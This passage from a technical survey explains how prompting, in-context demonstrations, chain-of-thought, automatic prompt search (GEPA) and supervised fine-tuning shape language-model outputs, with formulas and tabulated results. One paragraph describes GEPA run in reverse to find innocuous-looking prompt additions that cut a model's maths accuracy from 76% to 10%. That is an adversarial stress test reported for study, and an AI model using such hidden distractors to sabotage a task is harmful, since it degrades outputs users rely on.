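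The quantity rₙ is the average evidence per demonstration in favour of the rival. If it settles at a negative value, the rival's odds shrink exponentially as demonstrations accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model of text, provided that the pretraining text contains the intended task and each demonstration distinguishes it clearly enough from its rivals to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural form. Ordinary documents rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

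The formula also explains why more demonstrations eventually add little. Suppose there is one rival task, and each demonstration is five times more likely under the intended task. Suppose also that the model is right 90% of the time if it follows the intended task and 10% of the time otherwise. The table shows its score when the intended task starts with a probability of 1%, and when a clear instruction has already raised that to 50%.

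| Demonstrations | Score, starting from 1% | Score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 54.6% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With the instruction, the first demonstration adds 26.7 points and the fourth only half a point. Without the instruction, the third adds the most, but ten demonstrations are hardly better than five. Once the intended task has nearly all the probability, more demonstrations can do little more to identify it. (Whether any prompt can raise the 90% itself is a separate question, and there are theorems on the limits.) The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a later analysis in which the error is at most proportional to log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. Going from 1,000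 to 2,000 tokens lowers that bound ten times as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. Long sets of demonstrations are therefore most useful when the first few are consistent with many tasks. If every request needs the same set, it may be cheaper to use it as training data.

The choice of demonstrations matters for the same reason. "Albert Einstein was German" fits both nationality and country of birth, but "Rudyard Kipling was British" counts against country of birth, because Kipling was born in India. Good demonstrations are examples for which the likely misreadings of the task would give the wrong answer.

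The theory explains the effect of demonstration order less well. If demonstrations were independent pieces of evidence, their likelihoods would multiply to the same product in any order. Yet Xie and colleagues found that order affected accuracy even in small models trained on artificial data, so it is worth testing several orders before choosing one. They also found that in some settings the models did better with no demonstrations than with a few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended the Bayesian account to large language models.

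### Context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes what a prompt does inside a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the text so far into a vector for the current token. A second network then processes this vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix, W.

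Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, and a_C the vector with it. With the context, the second network starts from W a_C. It would start from exactly the same numbers if someone deleted the context and added this matrix to W:

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the denominator cancels and leaves W(a_C − a), so (W + ΔW)a = W a_C. The matrix ΔW has rank one. It acts only on the part of its input that lies along a, and it moves the result in only one direction. Of all the changes to W that give this match, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

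Because a and a_C depend on the current token, ΔW changes from one token to the next, so a prompt doesn't produce a single new model with weights W + ΔW. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged and that the context turns one token's vector from (1, 0) into (1, 1). The ΔW for that token adds the first coordinate to the second. The same ΔW has no effect on another token whose vector is (0, 1), although the context may well have changed that vector too. Fine-tuning, by contrast, makes one change to the weights and uses it for every token.

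Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that approximates the context's effect on many tokens at once. The approximation improved as they fitted it to more tokens, but they tested it only on a one-block transformer trained to fit linear relationships. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text and to later blocks, but its experiments also used small regression tasks.

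The equivalence holds for any prompt, even in a network with random weights, so it can't by itself explain why one prompt works better than another. The Bayesian account is more useful for that because it relates the output to what the demonstrations have in common. The two are compatible, since the equivalence describes how context enters the computation and the Bayesian account describes which outputs a well-trained model should then assign higher probability to.

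### Room for written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it gives its final answer, often with the sentence "Let's think step by step." If z is a reasoning trace and y a final answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

Asking for reasoning makes the model more likely to write useful intermediate steps, which the final answer can then build on. It also makes the output longer. In one example from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), an answer took 218 tokens with reasoning and 12 without.

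Whether the request still helps newer models depends on which kind of direct answer it is compared with. Ariel and colleagues used two kinds. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only the final result. For a forced answer, they wrote the start of the answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, or 64 on a benchmark with longer answers. Many models reasoned even when asked not to. On school mathematics questions, 29 open-weight models ran past 16 tokens in a third of their answers, despite an instruction to show no working "under any circumstances".

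The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a flagship model from Alibaba that the team ran with its built-in reasoning mode off.

| Benchmark | Requested answers over 16 tokens | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 79% | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

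Asking this model to reason therefore adds little on mathematics, because it usually reasons anyway. The reasoning itself still seems to help considerably, although forcing an answer and cutting it short may also hurt performance. The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off, so asking them to reason probably adds even less. Asking also adds little on tasks that need few steps. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain over forced answers was 0.7 points.

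This also explains some of the sensitivity to wording. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. For some models, the share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points across the versions, and all of these models were more accurate with the wordings that produced more long answers. The accuracy of forced answers hardly changed.

Demonstrations can also suppress reasoning. On GSM8K, placing five questions with bare answers before the real one lowered the accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points on average, but raised that of forced answers, which leave no room to reason, by 2.9. The examples hurt models that had room to reason by giving them short answers to imitate. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. On tasks that need several steps, demonstrations should therefore include the working or may be better left out.

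### Searching for a better prompt

A program can write and test prompts automatically. The best-known recent method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples and record the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any written feedback, such as an error message.
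2. Give this record to a language model, which diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same examples. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate validation set.
4. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation example.

The last step keeps specialised prompts in the search. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average score tended to get stuck after one early improvement.

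Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs for each task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
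| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA's largest leads came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the starting prompts contained very little guidance. Its HotpotQA prompt, for example, includes an instruction to use a second search to look for connected facts that the first one missed. Such an instruction is easy to write down but hard to discover from a score alone. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, where the difficulty lies more in carrying out the solution. But it barely improved on HotpotQA and got worse on IFBench, so a better-tuned training run might have reduced GEPA's lead. The comparison shows that prompt search can beat reinforcement learning for a given amount of compute, but not that its best achievable performance is higher.

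GEPA's instructions also did better than demonstrations found by search. With GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2, a method that optimises instructions and demonstrations together, raised the average score from 53.0 to 58.7. GEPA raised it to 65.2, with prompts up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's.

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined which part of GEPA matters by using it on an agent, built on GPT-5.4, that searches documents and writes reports with citations. When the feedback rated each aspect of the citations separately, the improvements carried over to new topics. When the team reduced the feedback to a single number, the new prompts did worse on new topics than the original prompt. A hand-written prompt based on the rules GEPA had found achieved much of the gain, so a careful prompt writer who reads the agent's failures may not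 need GEPA.

Some gains from prompt search come from learning a test's conventions. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. The winning prompt included instructions such as giving exact values rather than decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. This helps if users need that format, but the model may be no better at mathematics.

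A prompt tuned for one model may not suit another, so it is worth testing again when the model changes. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports worse transfer. A prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 raised that model's algebra score from 91.7% to 100%, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a hand-written step-by-step prompt did better than the tuned one on both of the study's tests. The study's scores are all multiples of 1/36, so some of these differences may be only two or three questions.

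Automatic prompt search suits tasks that recur often and have a reliable scoring method and a few dozen examples. It is harder when the model almost never solves the problems, because most candidate prompts score zero.

### Signs of a bad prompt

The first warning sign is a score that changes substantially when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. Testing five or ten paraphrases on the same questions will show this. If a more tolerant scorer removes the swings, the problem is the scoring. If the swings remain, the prompt may be ambiguous, or some versions may be suppressing the model's reasoning. When the scorer is a language model, its prompt needs the same test. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists ways such prompts vary, for example between "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge".

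Another is a gain that appears only on the examples used to choose the prompt. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, the score on the 24 validation tasks rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain less than half as large. Answers to training questions made up nearly half of the winning prompt, but they don't seem to explain the gap, because they didn't raise the score even on the questions they came from. The team attributes the gap to selection, since with seven candidates, few tasks and a noisy judge, the winning prompt's score is partly luck. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* describes the same error in people who revise a prompt until it works on the few inputs in front of them. The remedy in both cases is to test the prompt on examples, preferably on other topics, that played no part in writing or choosing it.

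Copying is easier to spot in the outputs than in the score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to the prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Its accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% after the search added a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The prompt also showed the required format with the placeholder "<final answer>", and the model ended most of its responses with those words instead of a number.

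Demonstrations carry a similar risk. If all three demonstrations in a prompt have the answer "positive", they fit the rule "always answer positive" as well as they fit the intended task. Researchers can test for this by replacing the demonstrations with others that have different answers. If the model's answers to the real questions move towards the answers in the new demonstrations, it is copying from the prompt.

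## What prompts cannot reach

Rewording can fix a bad prompt, but some output distributions may be out of reach for any prompt. Users are most likely to run into these limits when they need a skill the model lacks, a large amount of arbitrary detail, or outputs at exact frequencies. Theorems about the best possible prompt, or about extremely long prompts, mostly describe worst cases.

### Fixing tokens or fixing a property

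A user often wants only texts that have some property, such as stories without violence. In probability terms, the user wants to condition the model on that property, which means ruling out every text without it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. A prompt only fixes certain tokens, usually the opening ones, and the model continues from there. No set of opening tokens is equivalent to the condition that nothing violent happens anywhere in the text that follows.

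One reply is that the prompt can describe the property. A base model will mostly continue with legal chess moves if the prompt introduces a chess game, and a chat model will mostly avoid violence if the user asks it to. On this view, the gap is a matter of degree, and better prompts will narrow it.

Prompting a model for outputs with a given property is good enough for many purposes, but it differs from conditioning exactly on that property. Suppose 20% of a model's stories contain violence, and a request for peaceful stories lowers this to 2%. Exact conditioning would lower it to zero and keep the peaceful stories in their original relative proportions. The request might also increase the share of stories with talking animals, because people mostly make such requests when they want stories for children.

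Filtering comes closer to exact conditioning than prompting does. If a reliable checker discards every violent story, the remaining ones follow the model's distribution conditioned on stories without violence. If 20% of stories are violent, this takes an average of 1.25 attempts per accepted story, but getting a text with a property that occurs once in a million texts would take an average of a million attempts.

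Training can pay that cost in advance. The method that fits the argument best is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which rewards texts that have the property and penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a text y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A reward of −10β for violence, and zero otherwise, divides the odds of a violent story by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the example, violence would then occur in about one story in 88,000, and the peaceful stories would keep their proportions. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own peaceful stories has a similar target. Neither kind of training can easily produce texts that begin with the prime factors of a given 600-digit number, because practically no sample would be correct and so there would be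 nothing to reward or imitate.

### What a prefix does to attention

Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived a limit from the way a transformer processes text. Each attention layer contains several heads. For the current token, a head computes a score sⱼ for every token j in the text so far and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

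Its output is the weighted sum t = Σⱼ Aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. Now put one extra token in front of the text, with score s₀ and vector v₀. It takes a share of the attention equal to

a = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Σᵣ exp(sᵣ))

The other tokens' scores stay the same and only the denominator grows, so each old weight shrinks from Aⱼ to (1 − a)Aⱼ. The head's new output is therefore

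t_new = (1 − a)t + a·v₀

Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an extra token placed before them takes half the attention. Their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first still gets twice as much attention as the second. The extra token only shrinks the old output and adds a multiple of its value vector, v₀, which stays the same whatever text follows. A longer prefix adds more such vectors. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores so that the head attends to different tokens.

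Petrov and colleagues tested whether this matters using prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at the front of every layer. It can do everything a text prompt or soft prompt can do in the same positions, and more. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Training a one-vector prefix instead gave 0% accuracy on the descending task. The model had learned to pick out the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

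Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the skill. Another small model was trained on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one to every digit, and adding two. With no indication of which task to do, it scored about 25% on each. A trained prefix raised the score on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix also produced a new combination, sorting upwards and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a four-layer version, a LoRA adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trained values scored 0%, so the prefix's size can't explain its failure.

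The derivation is exact only for the first attention layer. There the prefix changes the head's output, which feeds into the next layer, so attention in later layers can change. Petrov and colleagues argue that these later effects are still more restricted than those of fine-tuning, but they did not prove a general limit for deep networks, and most of their tests used toy models. In an October 2023 version of their paper, they called soft prompts and prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In the abstract published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they softened this to "potentially less expressive" and wrote that the methods "may not be able to" learn tasks that need new attention patterns.

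If repeated attempts to prompt a large model fail on a task that seems unlike anything in its training text, it is reasonable to suspect that the model lacks a skill the task requires. This is hard to confirm because a large model has many skills that another prompt might combine to do the task.

### A model built to follow any program

*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a single transformer of fixed size that, with the right prompt, can compute anything a computer program can, for inputs of any length. This result seems at first to contradict the limits described above.

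In their proof, Qiu and colleagues treat the prompt as a program. They designed a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and a few instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a digit, or jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. They then constructed a transformer that carries out any list of these instructions and writes down each step. It needs to write down the steps because a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot determine, for inputs of every length, whether the number of ones is odd or even.

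This transformer can already run programs, and the prompt only specifies which one to run. The proof is therefore consistent with the experiments on small models, in which prefixes could select and combine existing skills. It doesn't establish that pretraining produces such an interpreter. It also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens. A trained model makes occasional mistakes, and a longer computation is more likely to contain one. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being free of errors, and a run of 10,000 steps has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

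Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, found a similar contrast for soft prompts. They constructed a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function whose output doesn't change too abruptly. But what a prompt can do depends heavily on the model. For a given single-layer transformer, they also constructed simple sets of examples that no soft prompt of any length could make it reproduce.

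### Trained vectors and real words

Limits on soft prompts also apply to prompts made of real words, because a soft prompt can use the vectors for real words. A soft prompt can still do things that a real-word prompt of the same length can't. With a vocabulary of three tokens, and questions and answers that are each one token long, there are 27 ways to assign an answer to each question. A prompt of one real token can select at most three of them, because there are only three such prompts. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single trained vector can select any of the 27.

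Soft prompts also produce more completions than typed prompts in a real model, LLaMA-7B, when it always outputs the most likely next token. All 32,000 possible one-token prompts together produced 24,426 different completions. A non-exhaustive search over vectors in the same position found 46,812 different ten-token completions. Most of the extra completions are probably useless, but the difference means that a result obtained with soft prompts may not carry over to prompts that a person can type.

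### Theorems about real-word prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied hard prompts, which are made only of vocabulary tokens. They measured success by the probability that a fixed model assigns to the required answer for each question.

Yu and colleagues first show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, when the prompt's length can grow only polynomially with the answer's. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. For any such list, they can construct a transformer and a task for which a good enough prompt exists exactly when the list can be satisfied. A fast method that always found the best prompt would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

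This is a worst-case result. Finding the best prompt may be much easier for ordinary models and tasks than for ones constructed to contain a logic puzzle, and few users need the best prompt. For example, the prompt search method GEPA raised scores with no guarantee of finding the best wording.

Yu and colleagues also proved that no single transformer can handle every task through prompting alone. They constructed questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt grows, so the model can't give each question its own answer. The theorem relies on answers of unlimited length. If answers have a maximum length and the designer knows the questions in advance, one transformer can produce any set of answers, given the right prompt. The theorem is also compatible with Turing-completeness, which concerns a transformer constructed for the purpose. That transformer can put all its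 attention on one token however long the text becomes, whereas the transformers that Yu and colleagues analyse have an upper limit on attention scores, so a single token's influence shrinks as the text grows.

### Very short and very long prompts

A prompt that is much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's average log-probability per token. If the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example as the square root of the answer's length, the effect on that average approaches zero as answers get longer. The prompt can strongly influence the beginning of the answer, but later most of the model's context is its own answer.

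Yu and colleagues conclude that short prompts such as "You are a mathematician" will rarely help a model that can't write a long proof. The theorem only partly supports this, because it scores a fixed answer and supplies all the earlier tokens of that answer at each step. A short prompt can therefore have a large effect that doesn't show in the average, as in the earlier example where a change at the first word switched almost every answer to French.

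Very long prompts fail differently. Once a prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model assigns almost the same probability to a given answer for any two questions with the same length and last token. With 100 such questions and 100 different answers, it would do little better than picking an answer at random. Yu and colleagues call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". How long the prompt has to be depends on the model, and their theorem gives no figure for any real one. For prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's, they proved only that some transformers avoid both problems on some tasks.

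A small additional test used 90 AIME problems. The short prompt asked for a strict, step-by-step proof. Each problem had its own medium prompt, a hint that condensed the solution to about a tenth of its length. The long prompt contained all 90 hints. The table gives the number of problems solved on the first try.

| Model | No prompt | Short instruction | Hint for this problem | All 90 hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
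| Qwen 7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen 14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA 70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The hints contained the main ideas of the solutions, so the gains show the value of being told how to solve a problem, not of a medium-length prompt. They also don't show how much a prompt without such help could raise success on hard problems. The last two columns show that each model solved 7 to 16 fewer problems when 89 irrelevant hints were added, and in some failures the model used an idea that belonged to another problem. Still, every model did far better with all 90 hints than with none, so the long prompt had not made them ignore the question. Irrelevant notes in a large collection will probably distract a model somewhat, and a user can reduce this by including only the notes relevant to the request.

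### Counting the possible prompts

There are too few short prompts to produce every possible long answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of 20 tokens. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the model always takes the most likely token, each prompt produces one set of answers. Prompts of 20 tokens can therefore produce at most one in 10²⁰⁷ of the possible sets, whatever the model's architecture. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of count to prove that, for any model, there are some long answers that no short prompt can produce.

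With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15.6 bits, so a prompt needs at least 65 tokens to specify any possible set of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. In practice, a model would need far more, because it can't read an arbitrary string of tokens as a perfectly compressed code.

Short prompts work well for rules the model can already apply, but badly for large amounts of unrelated detail. One short instruction is enough to have a model say whether each of 1,000 numbers is prime, as long as it can do the arithmetic. If the questions are whether each of 1,000 customers has paid, no rule connects the answers, so the facts have to be in a longer prompt, a database the model can search, or the weights.

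The huge number of possible prompts also makes it easier to find one that fits the test examples by luck. Yu and colleagues give a bound on the difference between a prompt's success rate on N examples and its rate on all cases of the same kind. With probability 1 − δ, for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T, the difference is at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

With a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes about 180,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that any 20-token prompt's accuracy on them is within ten percentage points of its accuracy on new data. The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt, including strings of nonsense. For a comparison of only seven prompts written in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, requires about 280. Prompt searches fall between these cases because they generate new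 candidates after seeing results on some of the examples. A separate test set can be much smaller because it is used to evaluate only the winning prompt.

### Searching for a chosen distribution

A user may want a prompt to produce particular probabilities, such as 30% for one answer and 70% for another, rather than a right answer or a kind of text, the targets discussed so far. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) tested how closely a prompt could make a model's next-token distribution match a target. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and searched automatically for the best five-position prompt, made of either real tokens or trained vectors. They measured the remaining distance as KL(target ‖ output).

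The searches came close to the target when its entropy was very low or very high, and did worst in between. A random target in that middle range assigns an arbitrary probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens. Targets in this range were easier to match if a few tokens stood out. Prompts made of trained vectors generally came closer than prompts made of real words, but they also failed on some targets.

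Models with random weights showed the same rise and fall, so pretraining isn't the cause. The team suspects the transformer architecture or the softmax. One known restriction is that the model computes all its logits from a single, much shorter vector. In the smallest GPT-2, 768 numbers determine 50,257 logits, so most combinations of logits are impossible whatever the prompt. The same restriction applies to fine-tuning with an adapter that leaves the final matrix unchanged.

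These failures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Targets produced by a language model were easier to match than random targets with the same entropy, even when they came from a model other than the one being prompted. A failed search also doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists, and the results depended on where the search started.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 chat models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. They repeated each request 1,000 times and compared the distribution of the answers with the one requested.

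They then trained LoRA adapters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. One version was trained on the exact probability of every possible next token, and the other used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on numbers drawn from the right distribution. Both reduced the typical error on new distributions by a median factor of two to four across the models.

To check that the adapters had learned more than one wording, the team also gave the parameters in a structured data format, put an irrelevant sentence about the weather before the request, and phrased the request as a polite question. For every model, the fine-tuned versions came closer to the target with their worst wording than the original did with its best. The table shows the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities from the target for four of the models, with the worse of the two fine-tuned versions shown for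 each.

| Model | Original, best wording | Fine-tuned, worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.10 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.96 | 0.36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.51 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.88 | 1.39 |

Four wordings are a small sample of possible prompts, and none gave the model any help with the task, so Baldelli and colleagues also tried asking the model to write a random string and work out its answer from that. This lowered Qwen3 14B's error on a subset of the new distributions from 0.25 to 0.16, compared with 0.08 after fine-tuning. However, only 60% of its answers with this method were valid numbers, and several other models did worse with the method than without it. Changing the temperature didn't close the gap either, since it never changes which token ranks first.

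The results are good evidence that simple rewording won't give these models accurate frequencies, though they don't rule out a better prompt. When the distribution is written down, a random number generator takes less compute and samples from it exactly, and a model with tools can call one. The training is more useful when nobody can list the possible answers in advance. When Baldelli and colleagues asked Qwen3 14B 100 times for something like a random city or animal, 11% of its answers were distinct on average. Training only on numerical distributions raised this to 49% for the version trained on exact probabilities and 36% for the one trained on samples.

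The training also made many of the models worse at arithmetic. On 100 school mathematics questions, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 62% correct to 2% or 3%, while Qwen3 14B improved slightly, from 86% to 88% or 90%. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on numbers with no reasoning before them may have shifted some models towards short answers on other tasks.

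## Changing the outputs with supervised fine-tuning

Baldelli and colleagues couldn't get accurate random numbers from their models by rewording the request, but training on examples brought the models much closer. Supervised fine-tuning suits outputs that are easier to show than to describe, but a developer has to collect the examples and choose how strongly to train on them.

### From demonstrations to a loss

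The developer first collects demonstrations, each consisting of an input x and a good answer y. Experts usually write the answers, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, but a larger model can also supply them. The training software feeds the model each input and answer together and records the probability the model gives to each token of the answer. The loss for one demonstration is

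−log p(y | x; θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y_before_t; θ)

If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, its loss is 0.51 + 1.20 = 1.71 nats. The sum covers only the answer tokens, so the model reads the input but isn't trained to predict it. At each position, the model sees the demonstration's earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else, so it isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes.

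Training lowers the average loss through many small changes to the weights, each based on a small batch of demonstrations. The loss on the training examples can keep falling because the model is memorising them. Developers therefore set some demonstrations aside and end training when the loss on them stops falling.

The held-out loss penalises a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, so developers also need a task score, such as accuracy for classification. If the two disagree, the task score is usually closer to what users care about, provided there are enough test examples to measure it well.

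### What the loss aims at

Let q(y | x) be the distribution of answers that the demonstrators would give to an input. With many demonstrations, the average loss for that input approaches

−Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x; θ) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution, q, to the model's, p. The loss on an answer, −log p, equals −log q + log(q/p). Averaged over the demonstrators' answers, the first term is the entropy H(q), which training can't change, and the second is the KL divergence.

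This direction of KL heavily penalises a model for giving very little probability to answers that demonstrators give. Suppose demonstrators write short answers 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time. A model that writes long answers only 0.1% of the time has a divergence of 0.88 nats. A model that keeps the demonstrators' four-to-one ratio of short to long answers, but puts a fifth of its probability on answers that no demonstrator would give, has a divergence of only 0.22 nats. A model that can't match the demonstrators exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability too widely, a risk that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) also describes.

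The model also learns to repeat the demonstrators' bad habits as often as they occur in the training data. If one answer in twenty is rude, and nothing in the input predicts which one, the loss is lowest when the model is rude one time in twenty. Adding more polite answers lowers this target rate, and deleting all the rude ones reduces it to zero.

Most datasets contain only one answer per input, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives each recorded answer a probability of 1, at which point it has memorised its examples. The model learns the range of answers the demonstrators might give by generalising across similar inputs, which is another reason to use the held-out loss to decide when to stop training.

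The opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q), lets a model drop some of what the target contains. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the two directions by training a 3-billion-parameter model to match a teacher version of itself. On questions about recent news, which the model couldn't answer beforehand, the usual direction gave 38% accuracy and the opposite one 11%. On tool use, where the model started at 34%, the scores were 66% and 56%. The opposite direction weights each token by the model's own probability, so facts the model almost never produces contribute little. However, both runs used settings from the main experiments, which followed the usual direction, so the gap may partly reflect the tuning.

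### One gradient step

To lower the loss, training uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in each number would affect it. For a single position, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of the model's probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's entry. A step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from the logits. The table shows one such step for the three-token vocabulary from earlier, with the third token as the correct one.

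| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.90 |
| Change in logit | −0.70 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Probability after | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Each probability in the last row is the old probability times the exponential of its logit's change, divided by the sum of these products. The products are 0.348, 0.164 and 0.246, and their sum is 0.757. The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.12 nats. The second token is wrong but becomes slightly more likely because its logit falls less than the first token's.

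Further steps of the same size raise the third token's probability to 0.58 and then 0.72. The push on its logit shrinks from 0.90 to 0.68 and then 0.42, so training changes the model most where it gives the demonstrated token a low probability.

### How the step affects other inputs

The table changes the logits directly, but real training can only change the weights, which the model uses for every input. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate the effect of one small step on another input as

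Δ log p(· | x_other) ≈ −η · A(x_other) · K(x_other, x_trained) · G(x_trained)

Here G is the gradient from the table, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K measures how much a weight change that moves the logits for one input also moves the logits for the other. If K is close to zero, training on one input hardly changes the answer probabilities for the other. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

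Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned several small language models on 5,000 demonstrations and tracked the log-probabilities of different answers to 500 of the questions. The demonstrated answers became steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them also became more likely at first, because they are similar to the demonstrated answers. As training continued, the paraphrases became less likely, because the rising probability of the demonstrated answers left less for all other answers, including good ones. Long training can therefore narrow the distribution even when the demonstrators would have accepted many wordings.

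For a given question, the answers to other questions in the training set also kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one reason why fine-tuned models sometimes put facts from one answer into another. The experiment measured probabilities and did not count such errors, so it supports this mechanism but doesn't show how often the mechanism causes them.

### Choosing the demonstrations

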